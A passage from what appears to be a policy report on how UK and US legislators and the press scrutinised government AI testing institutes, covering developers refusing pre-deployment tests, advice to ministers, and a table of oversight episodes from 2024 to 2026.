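So publishing refusals can encourage cooperation. However, if the government publishes both, a developer that expected an 80% chance of failure would lose 4 points on average by taking part, so it would prefer to refuse and lose 3. The companies with the most dangerous models would be the most likely to stay away, which is a strong reason for legal powers. The example also assumes that people notice a refusal and understand it. If hardly anybody knows about the institute, the 3-point loss shrinks towards zero,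 and developers no longer have this incentive to take part.

Advice to ministers is the least visible part of the work. The letter of 29 November is public because Burnham chose to publish it. Nobody outside government can say how many other letters there have been, or whether ministers followed the advice in them. In the American case, it is not clear which officials receive the centre's advice.

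### Did public attention come first?

In most of these cases, specialists noticed the problem before the public did. The science committee raised the lack of access in 2024, and members of Congress questioned NIST's research funding within weeks of the institute's announcement, both without needing voters to prompt them.

Public attention seems to have mattered more for what happened next. In 2024, when few people were interested, the science committee asked the government to name developers that refused access, and ministers offered a law that they did not pass. In 2026 newspapers named a developer, and the institute confirmed within weeks which model it lacked access to. Two cases are weak evidence, and ministers might have taken the second more seriously even without the headlines, because the government had changed and the models had become much more dangerous.

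Most of the attention also went to AI itself, and very little to the bodies that test it. In June 2026 a peer, quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Lords that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This used public opinion effectively, but it put pressure on ministers to pass a law, not on the government's AI institute to answer a committee's letter.

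| Episode | Who noticed first, and through what channel | What changed | When wider attention came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse tests, UK, 2024 | Science committee, in a report | Ministers promised a statutory footing in January 2025 but had not provided it by December 2026 | Little before or after |
| Delayed meeting, UK, July–September 2026 | Business and Trade Committee, in a request and then a letter | The institute offered a date when MPs were away; the outcome is unclear | AI was already in the news, but the delay was not what had drawn attention |
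| Call for a regulator, UK, November 2026 | Business and Trade Committee under its new name, after hearings | No new law by the start of December | Before, after a summer of AI incidents |
| Withheld model, UK, September–October 2026 | The Financial Times, then Ed Davey at Prime Minister's Questions | The institute confirmed that it lacked the model; a minister announced tests of other new models | Concern about AI came before; attention to the missing test came with the press report |
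| Letter to the Prime Minister, UK, November 2026 | The institute's directors, in private; Burnham then told MPs | Publication of the full letter, and a new Cabinet committee | Concern about AI came before; attention to the institute came after |
| Funding, bills and new name, US, 2023–2025 | Members of Congress, in letters, spending law and bills | Up to $10 million in 2024; the centre survived under a new name, without a statute | Little before |
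| Missing test reports, US, 2026 | Members of Congress, in questions from August | No clear result by mid-November | Concern about AI came before; press reports on the centre's staff came after |
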